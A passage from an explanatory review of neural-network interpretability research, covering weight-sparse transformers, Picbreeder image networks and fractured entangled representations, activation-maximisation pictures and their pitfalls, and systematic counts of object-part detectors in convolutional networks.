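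One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this has two important units in an early layer. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them.

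In another circuit, the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting what the model does on new inputs is stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description of each unit would be.

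Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in such models have a describable purpose across all kinds of text. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "words that introduce speech". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A good rule recovers most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule also worked on new text.

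Their most informative comparison uses two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the test, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary one. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, though those two differ in more than sparsity. Forcing most weights to zero therefore made the remaining ones easier to describe, but the large majority still had no short description that passed.

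Training sparse models takes much more computation than adding the part penalty or the concept units. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, adds that the models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. The results also come from language models, so they don't show whether a sparse convolutional network would develop eye or mouth detectors.

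Some units in these models still respond to several unrelated concepts, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider layers might separate those concepts. But they also think a little superposition may be useful to a network, in which case training would keep producing some shared units even when connections are scarce.

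## Small networks in which every hidden unit can be seen

A test of whether a unit detects eyes can mislead if it leaves out images of similar things, such as headlamps. This problem doesn't arise in a network whose only input is a position in a picture, because we can try every position and draw each hidden unit's complete behaviour as an image. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to compare two ways of producing the same picture. The pictures looked identical, but the hidden units that produced them were very different.

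### Drawing a picture pixel by pixel

For each pixel, the network receives four numbers: the horizontal position x, the vertical position y, a multiple of the distance from the centre, and the constant 1. It returns three numbers that set the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. To draw a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the computer runs the network 65,536 times.

Each hidden unit produces one number per pixel, so its activations form a picture too. A unit that computes x produces a smooth ramp from left to right. A unit that computes |x|, the distance from the vertical centre line, produces a symmetrical picture. Since these networks draw objects instead of recognising them, an "eye unit" here is one whose picture marks where the eyes go.

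The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by neural networks. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The software then made the next 15 by randomly altering the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding units or connections. Users could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue from it. The networks started very small and grew over many generations, and people eventually bred pictures of skulls, butterflies, apples and cars.

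In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Kenneth Stanley, who co-created Picbreeder and co-wrote the 2025 paper, recalls that users who found recognisable pictures had mostly not been looking for them. He also says that the comparison with ordinary training began as a casual experiment. He and Joel Lehman saw the difference in the hidden units and developed a hypothesis about it years later.

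### The same skull from two networks

The evolved networks have irregular wiring, in which a unit may feed another several layers later. Kumar and colleagues gave the skull's network new random weights and trained it in the usual way, by gradient descent. All three attempts got stuck before the network could draw the skull.

Kumar and colleagues therefore converted the evolved network into ordinary layers, where each unit can receive input from every unit in the previous layer. Extra units copy values forward until a later layer uses them, so the converted network does the same calculation as the original. They then gave a second network the same layers and random starting weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the evolved skull's colour at every pixel, and this time gradient descent succeeded.

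In the evolved network, symmetrical hidden pictures appear in the early layers and persist through the later ones. Different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network has only 24 distinct hidden pictures, and the rest are copies. The gradient-trained network has many more, and they look like a disorderly patchwork. There, the two sides of the skull apparently don't become symmetrical until the output layer.

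Kumar and colleagues found similar results for the other two pictures they compared. The gradient-trained butterfly network represents the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network has separate units for the stem, the body and the background, while the gradient-trained one represents the stem and body together.

So one network can have units for nameable parts such as eyes and mouths, while another draws the same eyes and mouth without clear units for them. This agrees with the proof by Braun and colleagues that networks can compute the same function with many different hidden outputs. The comparison also shows that ordinary training can produce a disorderly network even when the same layers could hold an orderly one.

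### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call the pattern in the gradient-trained networks a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a network represents the same information more than once instead of reusing it, and "entangled" means that things that should be separate influence one another. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large models too.

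Suppose a network has to draw two eyes along one row of pixels, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. It could first compute u = |x| and then set the brightness to max(0, 1 − 5|u − 0.5|). Or it could draw each eye separately, with max(0, 1 − 5|x − 0.5|) + max(0, 1 − 5|x + 0.5|). Both formulas give the same brightness at every pixel, but the second is fractured because it contains the eye's shape twice.

To illustrate entanglement, suppose one hidden unit draws eyes + mouth and another draws eyes − mouth, as in the earlier face example. Adding twice the first drawing to the second gives the eyes a brightness of 3 and the mouth a brightness of 1.

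| Hidden units | Change to one number | What happens to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One description of both eyes | Eye position from 0.5 to 0.6 | Both eyes move outwards |
| Separate descriptions of the left and right eye | Right eye's position from 0.5 to 0.6 | Only the right eye moves |
| One unit for eyes, one for the mouth | Weight on the eye unit from 3 to 3.5 | Only the eyes get brighter |
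| Eyes + mouth, eyes − mouth | Weight on the first unit from 2 to 2.5 | The eyes and the mouth both get brighter |

Kumar and colleagues made changes like these in the real networks using weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight gradually, kept the others fixed and watched how the picture changed. One weight in the evolved skull network controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem around the top of the apple. Sweeps of the gradient-trained skull network produced meaningless distortions that usually broke the skull's symmetry. In the gradient-trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

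Kumar and colleagues published every sweep, so readers can check whether the examples are typical. But judging a sweep takes some discretion. The wink breaks the skull's symmetry, just as the shift of one eye listed in the table does, yet they count the wink as orderly because the rest of the skull stays intact.

Sweeps also resemble the process that produced the evolved networks. Picbreeder made new pictures by randomly changing weights, and people kept the ones they liked. A network whose pictures were ruined by small weight changes would probably have had few descendants. The gradient-trained networks were never selected this way, so their worse results on the test aren't surprising. The pictures from hidden units are stronger evidence in this respect, because users never saw them.

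### Objections to the comparison

The gradient-trained network might contain orderly features that are hard to see because they don't line up with single units. In the face example, a rotation would recover the eye unit and the mouth unit. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew each layer of the skull network along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The pictures looked slightly more organised, but nothing like those from the evolved network.

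Other rotations might have worked better, but there are too many to try them all. Kumar and colleagues therefore also changed groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved network still produced sensible variations on its picture and the gradient-trained one still produced distortions, so the choice of coordinates probably doesn't explain the difference.

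Another objection is that the disorder might come from the units' activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's total input into its output. The evolved networks use an unusual mixture, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve gives the same output for x and −x, so it can produce symmetry in one step. Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with ReLU alone. The hidden pictures now resembled skulls, but with irregular fine patterns on top that cancelled out at the output, so the mixture of functions can't be the main cause of the disorder.

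The effect of human selection is harder to separate from that of the training method. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything like a skull. Later pictures inherited both. The gradient-trained network learned the skull directly, without learning symmetry first. Kumar and colleagues think this difference in path explains much of the difference in the hidden units. But Picbreeder also started with small networks, used few connections and relied on people who like symmetry, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each of these contributed.

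They also caution that the problem isn't limited to gradient descent. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human users and gave it a fixed picture to reproduce. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks for the same pictures. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm, though a larger network isn't necessarily more entangled.

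The most serious limitation is that each network learns only one picture. A network can draw one skull perfectly by treating its two sides as unrelated. If it had to draw thousands of different skulls, learning the symmetry once might be much easier. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility but suggest that more examples might just produce more fracture with a lower error, and they didn't test which happens.

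### The effect of depth and wiring

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent can find orderly solutions if the network has a suitable shape. They call a solution compositional if it builds the picture from reusable parts. They first kept the wiring of an evolved Picbreeder network, randomized its weights and retrained it. With the right training settings, many hidden pictures became symmetrical, though the result was fragile and less orderly than the original. Wiring therefore seems to explain part of the difference that Kumar and colleagues found.

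They then looked for suitable wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. They trained a fully connected network, searched each layer for pairs of units with similar hidden pictures, and disconnected one unit in each pair. They then retrained the network and repeated the process. In one case, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units had clearer and more symmetrical pictures. Three established pruning methods didn't produce such pictures when they left about as many weights, so having few connections isn't enough.

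Depth mattered just as much. The skull network developed orderly units with 12 layers, but not with 11 or 13. Pictures that were harder to compress tended to need more layers, and Do and colleagues used this to predict the best depth to within about six layers. Because one layer can make the difference, anyone using the prediction would still have to try many depths.

They also trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, with an extra input to select the picture. The network showed no compositional structure, even after pruning. This is some evidence that training on more pictures wouldn't solve the problem, but a network can reuse much less across three unrelated objects than across three skulls.

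The hidden pictures are better evidence than the numerical scores in this work, which are difficult to interpret. Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight and asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to compare the pictures before and after. They describe a weight as compositional if the picture still shows the same object. But in the prompt they print, they ask whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, for example by losing a part. A weight with no visible effect would therefore count as compositional under their description but not under the prompt.

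Their theoretical explanation is also inconsistent. They argue that compositional solutions make up a shrinking share of all good solutions as layers get wider. For a task with three parts, they calculate that this share is about 0.26% at the best width and depth, but elsewhere they argue that it approaches 100% at that same width and depth. A small simulation still supports the general trend, because networks that combined three striped patterns found compositional solutions most often with six units per layer and less often with more. However, Lecomte and colleagues calculate that wider layers should have fewer accidental collisions between features, so extra width may help in that way even if it makes compositional solutions less common.

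### Rewarding regular units

Neither study shows whether gradient descent can produce orderly units without such a careful choice of depth and wiring. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, changed the training error instead. They added a second network, called a unified factored organizer, to encourage regular patterns in the first.

The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs an approximation of the input from them. In one version, it compresses the 65,536 values of a single hidden unit's picture to two numbers. A simple symmetrical picture should be easier to reconstruct from two numbers than an irregular patchwork. The main network learns to reduce E(task) + λ × E(reconstruction), where λ sets how strongly training favours regular pictures.

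Sheppard and colleagues keep this pressure effective in two ways. They rescale every unit's activations to the same mean and spread, so the main network can't reduce the reconstruction error just by making its activations smaller. They also train the autoencoder only on the values it already reconstructs best, which in this version are a quarter of each picture. Otherwise the autoencoder might learn to reproduce the irregular patterns, which would weaken the pressure on the main network to remove them.

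In successful runs, gradient descent produced a network that drew the butterfly and whose hidden units showed much more regular and symmetrical pictures than after ordinary training. Many units were near copies of one another. A second version compressed the activations of a whole layer at each pixel, and many of its units showed the butterfly's overall shape. Both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random starting weights, and Sheppard and colleagues don't report how often units matched a wing or another named part.

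Do and colleagues removed duplicate units to make their networks more orderly. Hidden units can evidently form regular pictures even when some are redundant, although the redundancy may make it harder to find a small set of reusable parts.

Sheppard and colleagues next tested whether regularity helps a network learn a general rule. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. It typically learned that half within 1,000 steps but took tens of thousands more to solve the other half, a delay known as grokking.

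For each version, the table gives the median number of steps, across eight runs, before the network solved at least 99% of the unseen problems. All versions used weight decay. Attention weights, which a transformer calculates for each input, determine how much one position in the text draws on another.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Autoencoder trained on its best reconstructions | Autoencoder trained on everything | Autoencoder never trained |
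|---|---|---|---|
| Each hidden unit across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| Each layer's hidden units, one problem at a time | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only one run succeeded |
| Each layer's attention weights, one problem at a time | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

Without an autoencoder, the median was 98,000 steps. The largest improvement, to 8,000, came from making attention weights regular, so it isn't evidence about hidden units. For hidden units, the best result was 31,000. An autoencoder with fixed random weights reduced the median to 41,000, which suggests that most of that gain came from forcing the activations into a simpler form rather than from what the autoencoder learned. The step counts exclude the work of training the autoencoder.

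These results weaken the idea that orderly units need human selection or a long evolutionary search. Like Zhang, Wu and Zhu's work with a part penalty, they suggest that joint training can produce more readable units if those units lower the error.

### From small drawings to large networks

Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in large language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers all three times it was asked, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 answered correctly, but its answers alone can't show whether it learned one general procedure or just more separate ones. Stanley said on The Jim Rutt Show that the evidence from large models is indirect and not proof, and that the networks in his experiments were tiny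 by comparison.

He also rejected the suggestion that the tangled networks might be good in a way people don't yet understand, because mixing unrelated things makes a system harder to build on. Sheppard and colleagues are more cautious in the 2026 paper. They warn that an unreadable representation isn't necessarily bad, and that researchers can't yet tell a jumble of separate rules from an unfamiliar but effective solution. They also acknowledge Nick Cammarata's opposing view that networks are easier to understand than people had thought.

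The two papers also differ on polysemantic units. Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition and polysemanticity are probably consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry. Sheppard and colleagues say they don't mean to imply that polysemanticity accompanies such circuitry. The later position fits the evidence better, since in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features share units in neat geometric patterns when there are too few units for each to have its own.

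Large image classifiers also differ from these drawing networks in using convolutional layers, which apply the same filter everywhere in an image. One set of weights can therefore detect similar shapes on the left and right of a face, which rules out one kind of fracture that appeared in the skull and butterfly networks. But a classifier can still learn separate detectors for cat eyes and dog eyes, or mix either with something unrelated.

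## Pictures of what units respond to, and the origin of the eyes-and-mouths example

People can see everything a hidden unit does in a network that draws one picture, but not in an image classifier, because there are far too many possible photographs to try. For classifiers, researchers instead make pictures of whatever activates a unit most, and these pictures are much of the evidence for part detectors. In the familiar account, the first layer detects edges, the second eyes and mouths, and the third faces. The best-known early pictures that fit this account come from a network trained one layer at a time.

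### Face parts without end-to-end training

In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (2009), Lee, Grosse and colleagues reported that the three layers of their network learned "edge detectors, object parts, and objects respectively". They gave a fuller account in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (2011).

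Lee and colleagues' network has sliding filters like the tutorial network, but it learns without class labels. Each layer is a statistical model of its input, and training adjusts the layer's weights to make that input more probable under the model. They trained the first layer, froze its weights, and used its activations as training data for the second layer, then did the same for the third. They suggested that training all the layers jointly afterwards might work better, but the pictures come from layer-by-layer training.

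Training also kept each filter's average activation close to a small target, such as 0.005, so that each filter was active in only a few places. Without this sparsity constraint, the first layer did not learn edges.

The first layer learned from photographs of natural scenes. The second and third layers learned from at most 100 images of a single category, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. Each picture of a second-layer filter is a sum of the first-layer filters, scaled by that second-layer filter's weights. In the face network, the second-layer pictures looked like parts of faces, and the third-layer pictures looked more like whole faces.

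Lee and colleagues also measured how specific single features were. They trained one network on faces, one on motorbikes and one on cars, then tested how well each feature picked out its own network's category from images of all three. A feature scores 1 if every image in that category activates it more than any image from the other two does. A feature that responded at random would score about 0.33 if the categories were equally common.

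| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

These scores measure whether a feature distinguishes faces from vehicles, without using any labels for where the eyes and mouths are. An eye detector would score well, but so would a detector for the shadow under a chin, as long as cars and motorbikes had nothing similar. The upper layers of the face network had also learned only from faces, so it isn't surprising that their features were specific to faces.

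In a further test, the upper layers learned from an unlabelled mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes. The second layer learned some parts specific to one category and others shared by several, and the third layer was more specific to whole objects. The result therefore didn't depend entirely on using one category, but it still relied on layer-wise training with a sparsity constraint, so these pictures can't show that end-to-end training produces detectors for eyes and mouths.

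### A face unit from unlabelled video

Another famous unit came from a much larger network, with a billion weights. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained it without labels on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They pointed out that the face images used by Lee and colleagues were aligned and all came from one chosen category, which is itself a kind of supervision. The YouTube frames were much more varied.

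The network had three stages, and each stage learned to reconstruct its own input while keeping its activity sparse. Le and colleagues trained all the stages jointly on the sum of their errors. This falls between layer-wise and end-to-end training, because the stages learned together but each had its own target. The network wasn't convolutional, since it had separate weights for each position in the image.

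The researchers tested every unit on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. The best unit separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would give 64.8%, and the best unit in the same network before training reached 67.0%. The best of 100,000 image patches, used directly as filters, reached 74.0%. When they trained the network without images that had detectable faces, the best unit reached only 72.5%, so the original unit had evidently learned from faces.

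It still made about 6,800 mistakes. The researchers also chose the best unit and its threshold using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. They tested for whole faces, not for eyes or mouths.

Le and colleagues checked the unit with two kinds of picture that are now standard. One is a selection of the real images that activate a unit most. The other is an artificial image optimised to excite the unit, produced by a technique called activation maximization or feature visualization. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic rule, x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x, where x is the image, a is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The calculation is much like backpropagation in training, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. For a first-layer unit that is active, the gradient is the filter's weights, so the image comes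 to resemble the filter. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the image changes, and the search may stop at an image that isn't the best one.

For the face unit, both methods produced faces.

### Units in networks trained on labels

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined an eight-layer network of the kind textbooks usually describe, trained end to end on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they found the nine strongest activations and traced each back to the pixels. To do this, they set every other activation in the layer to zero, then reversed the network's operations one layer at a time, returning each pooled value to its original position. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph that emphasizes the structures that contributed most to the activation.

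Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to textures such as mesh. In the fourth layer, one unit responded to dog faces and another to birds' legs, and some fifth-layer units responded to whole objects such as keyboards. Zeiler and Fergus showed a random subset of units rather than only the clearest ones. These results support the general progression from simple to complex, but they don't show a layer of eyes and mouths followed by a layer of faces. Dogs' eyes and noses stood out in the pictures for a unit that responded to the whole face.

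To test for parts more directly, they covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and recorded which activations rose and which fell. They scored how much these changes differed from dog to dog. In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for random regions, so the layer responded to the loss of an eye in a similar way across dogs. This doesn't require an eye unit, though, because covering an eye removes a similar dark, round shape from every photograph. By the seventh layer, the difference between face parts and random regions had almost disappeared.

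Zeiler and Fergus also moved a grey square across single photographs. In a picture of a car, the most active fifth-layer unit responded to the lettering, but the network's answer depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the most active unit responded to people's faces, but the answer depended on a dog. A unit can therefore respond strongly to a face that has little effect on the answer.

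Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found a unit that detects human faces in the fifth layer of a network very similar to AlexNet. This is surprising because ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the network was trained to recognise, don't include faces. When they connected the network to a webcam and moved around, the unit, number 151, kept responding to faces as the size, pose and lighting changed. They suggest that the network learned to detect faces because faces provide useful partial information for recognising the classes it does have.

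The unit's nine strongest images all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face and a lion's face, so it wasn't a human face detector, although "face detector" still seems reasonable. Another unit was harder to name because its nine strongest images showed dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that many units in the later convolutional layers correspond to natural parts such as wheels and faces, but that some don't.

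### A car detector made from windows and wheels

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, also examined the weights that connect units. A unit with large positive weights from a wheel detector at the bottom of its filter should activate when wheels appear in that position. They found such a unit in a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. It responded to cars, and its weights favoured windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

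This is stronger evidence for part detectors than pictures alone, because it shows how a later unit uses the earlier ones. It also partly answers the worry that the wheel detector responds to any dark disc. If it did, we wouldn't expect its connection to the car unit to depend so clearly on position.

The dog-head detectors they traced were more complicated. Over three layers, the network had one set of units for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and each set inhibited the other. Later units responded to heads facing either way. Units for eyes, snouts and fur contributed to these detectors. This arrangement surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could simply have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

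In the layer after the car detector, the network spread the car feature over several units that mainly responded to dogs, rather than keeping a separate unit for cars. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. A clear part-based detector can therefore feed directly into units that are hard to name.

The InceptionV1 unit mentioned earlier, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, is in a later layer. Olah and colleagues report that it also responds to cats' legs. Its optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit doesn't seem to respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share. An earlier article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), described the same unit as responding to cats, foxes and cars. The unit is polysemantic in both descriptions, but they differ on what it responds to, so even careful observers can describe the same unit differently.

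After thousands of hours of studying units, Olah and colleagues believed that most units, or sometimes combinations of units, were understandable, but they had checked only some thoroughly. For units that detect curves, they used seven kinds of evidence, including artificial drawings of curves and hand-written weights that behaved much like the learned ones. They acknowledged that some of these checks take much more work for complex features such as heads. They had also seen similar features in several networks, but only simple features, and they called that evidence anecdotal. A few well-studied examples can show that part detectors exist, but not how common they are, which requires a systematic count.

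### What the strongest images leave out

The unit that responded to both dogs and flowers shows a general problem with looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose a collection contains 100 dog faces, 1,000 flowers and 8,900 other images. A unit has an activation of 10 for every dog face, 6 for every flower and 0 for everything else. The nine images with the highest activations are all dog faces, but flowers account for 6,000 of the unit's total activation of 7,000.

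Images can also share something that people don't notice. One unit that Zeiler and Fergus examined responded most strongly to nine images that seemed to have little in common. They traced the activations back to the pixels and found that the unit responded to grass in the background.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar problem in vision transformers, newer networks that divide an image into small patches. Features in the early layers often respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one, so it is hard to tell from the whole image what activated them. The paper therefore shows the patches with the strongest activations instead.

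### Why optimised images need constraints

An image optimised to excite a unit can separate what the unit responds to from what merely tends to appear with it. If a unit responds to grass, optimisation does not favour adding the animals that usually stand on it. But without further constraints, optimisation usually produces noise and fine patterns that excite the unit but are meaningless to people.

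Yosinski and colleagues reduced this problem by repeatedly shrinking extreme pixel values, blurring the image, and removing pixels that were faint or contributed little. They tried 300 combinations of settings and chose four after looking at the results. The images include recognisable wheels, eyes and faces, but the researchers chose diverse, easily interpreted examples for their main display. They also published images for every filter, so readers can check the rest.

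A single optimised image can still suggest the wrong name for a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, the image for one InceptionV1 unit showed two eyes below curved edges, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When several images were optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Real photographs supported the idea that the unit detects fur texture, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. However, the article warns that forcing the images to differ can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

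Another way to make the images look natural is to use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but it can be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or the second model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MaCo, a method that doesn't use a second model. It treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each pattern at its average in real photographs, and changes only how the patterns line up. This makes the images more realistic and works on very large vision models.

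### When optimised images are wrong

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimised images can be completely unrelated to what a unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from artificial images. A new unit copied the response of a feather unit when the input was a photograph and that of a doughnut unit when it was an artificial image. Optimising an image for the new unit therefore produced doughnuts, although the unit responded to feathers in photographs. With similar circuits for every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

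They used a different method on a ResNet-50. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so they added components that became active only at those high levels. All 512 units in one hidden layer then had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Ordinary networks don't contain such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimised images for its output units, whose meanings are known, and compared the hidden activations these images produced with those produced by photographs. On their scale, photographs of the same class had a similarity of 1 and photographs of different classes 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, an optimised cat image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane would be, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

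This is good evidence that optimised images for output units don't show how a network processes photographs, but weaker evidence that the same is true for hidden units, which Geirhos and colleagues didn't test in this way.

They also proved that knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest generally isn't enough to predict its other responses. For example, suppose two units take the same two pixels as input, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their optimised images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

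For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the images that most and least activate a unit can guarantee a better prediction of its activation than the midpoint between its highest and lowest values. This is a worst-case result, so optimised images may still be informative most of the time. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm them. The criticism applies less to the work on the car detector, because that work also relies on the weights between units.

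### Newer pictures of features

Recent work often applies the same techniques to combinations of units. *SALVE* (2025) optimises images to activate the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned set. To suppress meaningless patterns, it penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image at each step. Using these features instead of single units may help if single units respond to several unrelated things, but the optimised image still shows only what activates a feature most strongly.

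*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to show more of that range. The researchers object to selecting only images above an activation threshold, because a slight change to the threshold can replace many of the images and change what the feature seems to mean. Instead, they make each image more likely to appear the more it activates the feature. The probability is proportional to p(x) × exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is how common the image is in the world, s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly activation counts.

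Applying this formula to the invented dog-and-flower unit shows the difference:

| How the images are chosen | Dog faces | Flowers | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| The nine strongest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted, β = 0.5 | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Weighted, β = 1 | 84% | 15% | Under 1% |

Weighting reveals the flowers, but the choice of β largely determines how important they seem.

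Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same average activation on an artificial two-dimensional problem. The weighted samples stayed closer to the original distribution and changed less when the target activation changed slightly. They then used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce samples for features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. The generator makes the samples look natural, but it has also learned what animals look like. If it draws a cat around a patch of fur that activates a feature, the cat will probably have eyes whether or not the feature responds to them.

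## Counting part detectors in convolutional networks

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) systematically counted how many of 105 labelled object parts AlexNet's filters could find, and then how many of the filters responded to any part that people could name.

### Turning filters into part detectors

The labels came from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used 16 kinds of object and left out very small parts, such as eyebrows. Their AlexNet had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to locate objects.

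Every peak in a feature map counted as a detection, with the activation as its confidence. A fifth-layer activation has a receptive field that covers most of the object, which is far too large a box for a cat's ear. A small linear model, trained separately for each pair of filter and part, therefore moved and resized the box, using the peak's position and the activations around it. A detection was correct if the overlap between the box and the real part was at least 40% of their combined area. Each filter's score for a part, called average precision, ranges from 0 to 100 and is high only if the filter finds most examples of the part with few false alarms. The best fifth-layer filter for each part scored 6.1 on average without the linear model and 19.0 with it.

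One filter might respond to wheels seen from the side and another to wheels seen at an angle, so the researchers also looked for filters that worked well together. Their search program started with 200 random combinations and recombined the best ones for 100 rounds. The average score rose to 24.2. Using all 256 filters gave only 9.2, because the irrelevant ones added false alarms.

The test also favored the filters by using images that contained little besides the object, taken from photographs the network had trained on. Still, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues considered a part somewhat reliably detected. When false alarms were ignored and a combination only had to find more than half of a part's examples, 71 parts passed. For many parts, then, the layer has filters that respond to the part but also to many other things.

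### Eyes, ears, noses and mouths

The parts that passed were mostly large, such as torsos, or distinctive, such as wheels. The table gives fifth-layer scores for some of them and for several parts of the face.

| Part | Best single filter | Best combination | Filters in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's eye | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Horse's ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Cat's ear | 17.5 | 20.3 | 10 |
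| Cow's muzzle | 16.7 | 26.2 | 22 |
| Horse's head | 16.1 | 27.7 | 22 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Horse's torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |

Cats' eyes and both kinds of ear scored below 30. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues printed scores for 27 of the 105 parts, none of them a nose or a mouth. The closest is a cow's muzzle, which includes both and also scored below 30. Whole heads scored much higher, at least for people, cats and cows.

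Cats' eyes are also unusual because earlier layers found them more easily than later ones. A combination of three second-layer filters scored 12.0, about twice the fifth-layer score. Those filters may respond to any small dark disc. The test wouldn't reveal this because it used only images of cats, so buttons and wheel hubs couldn't cause false alarms.

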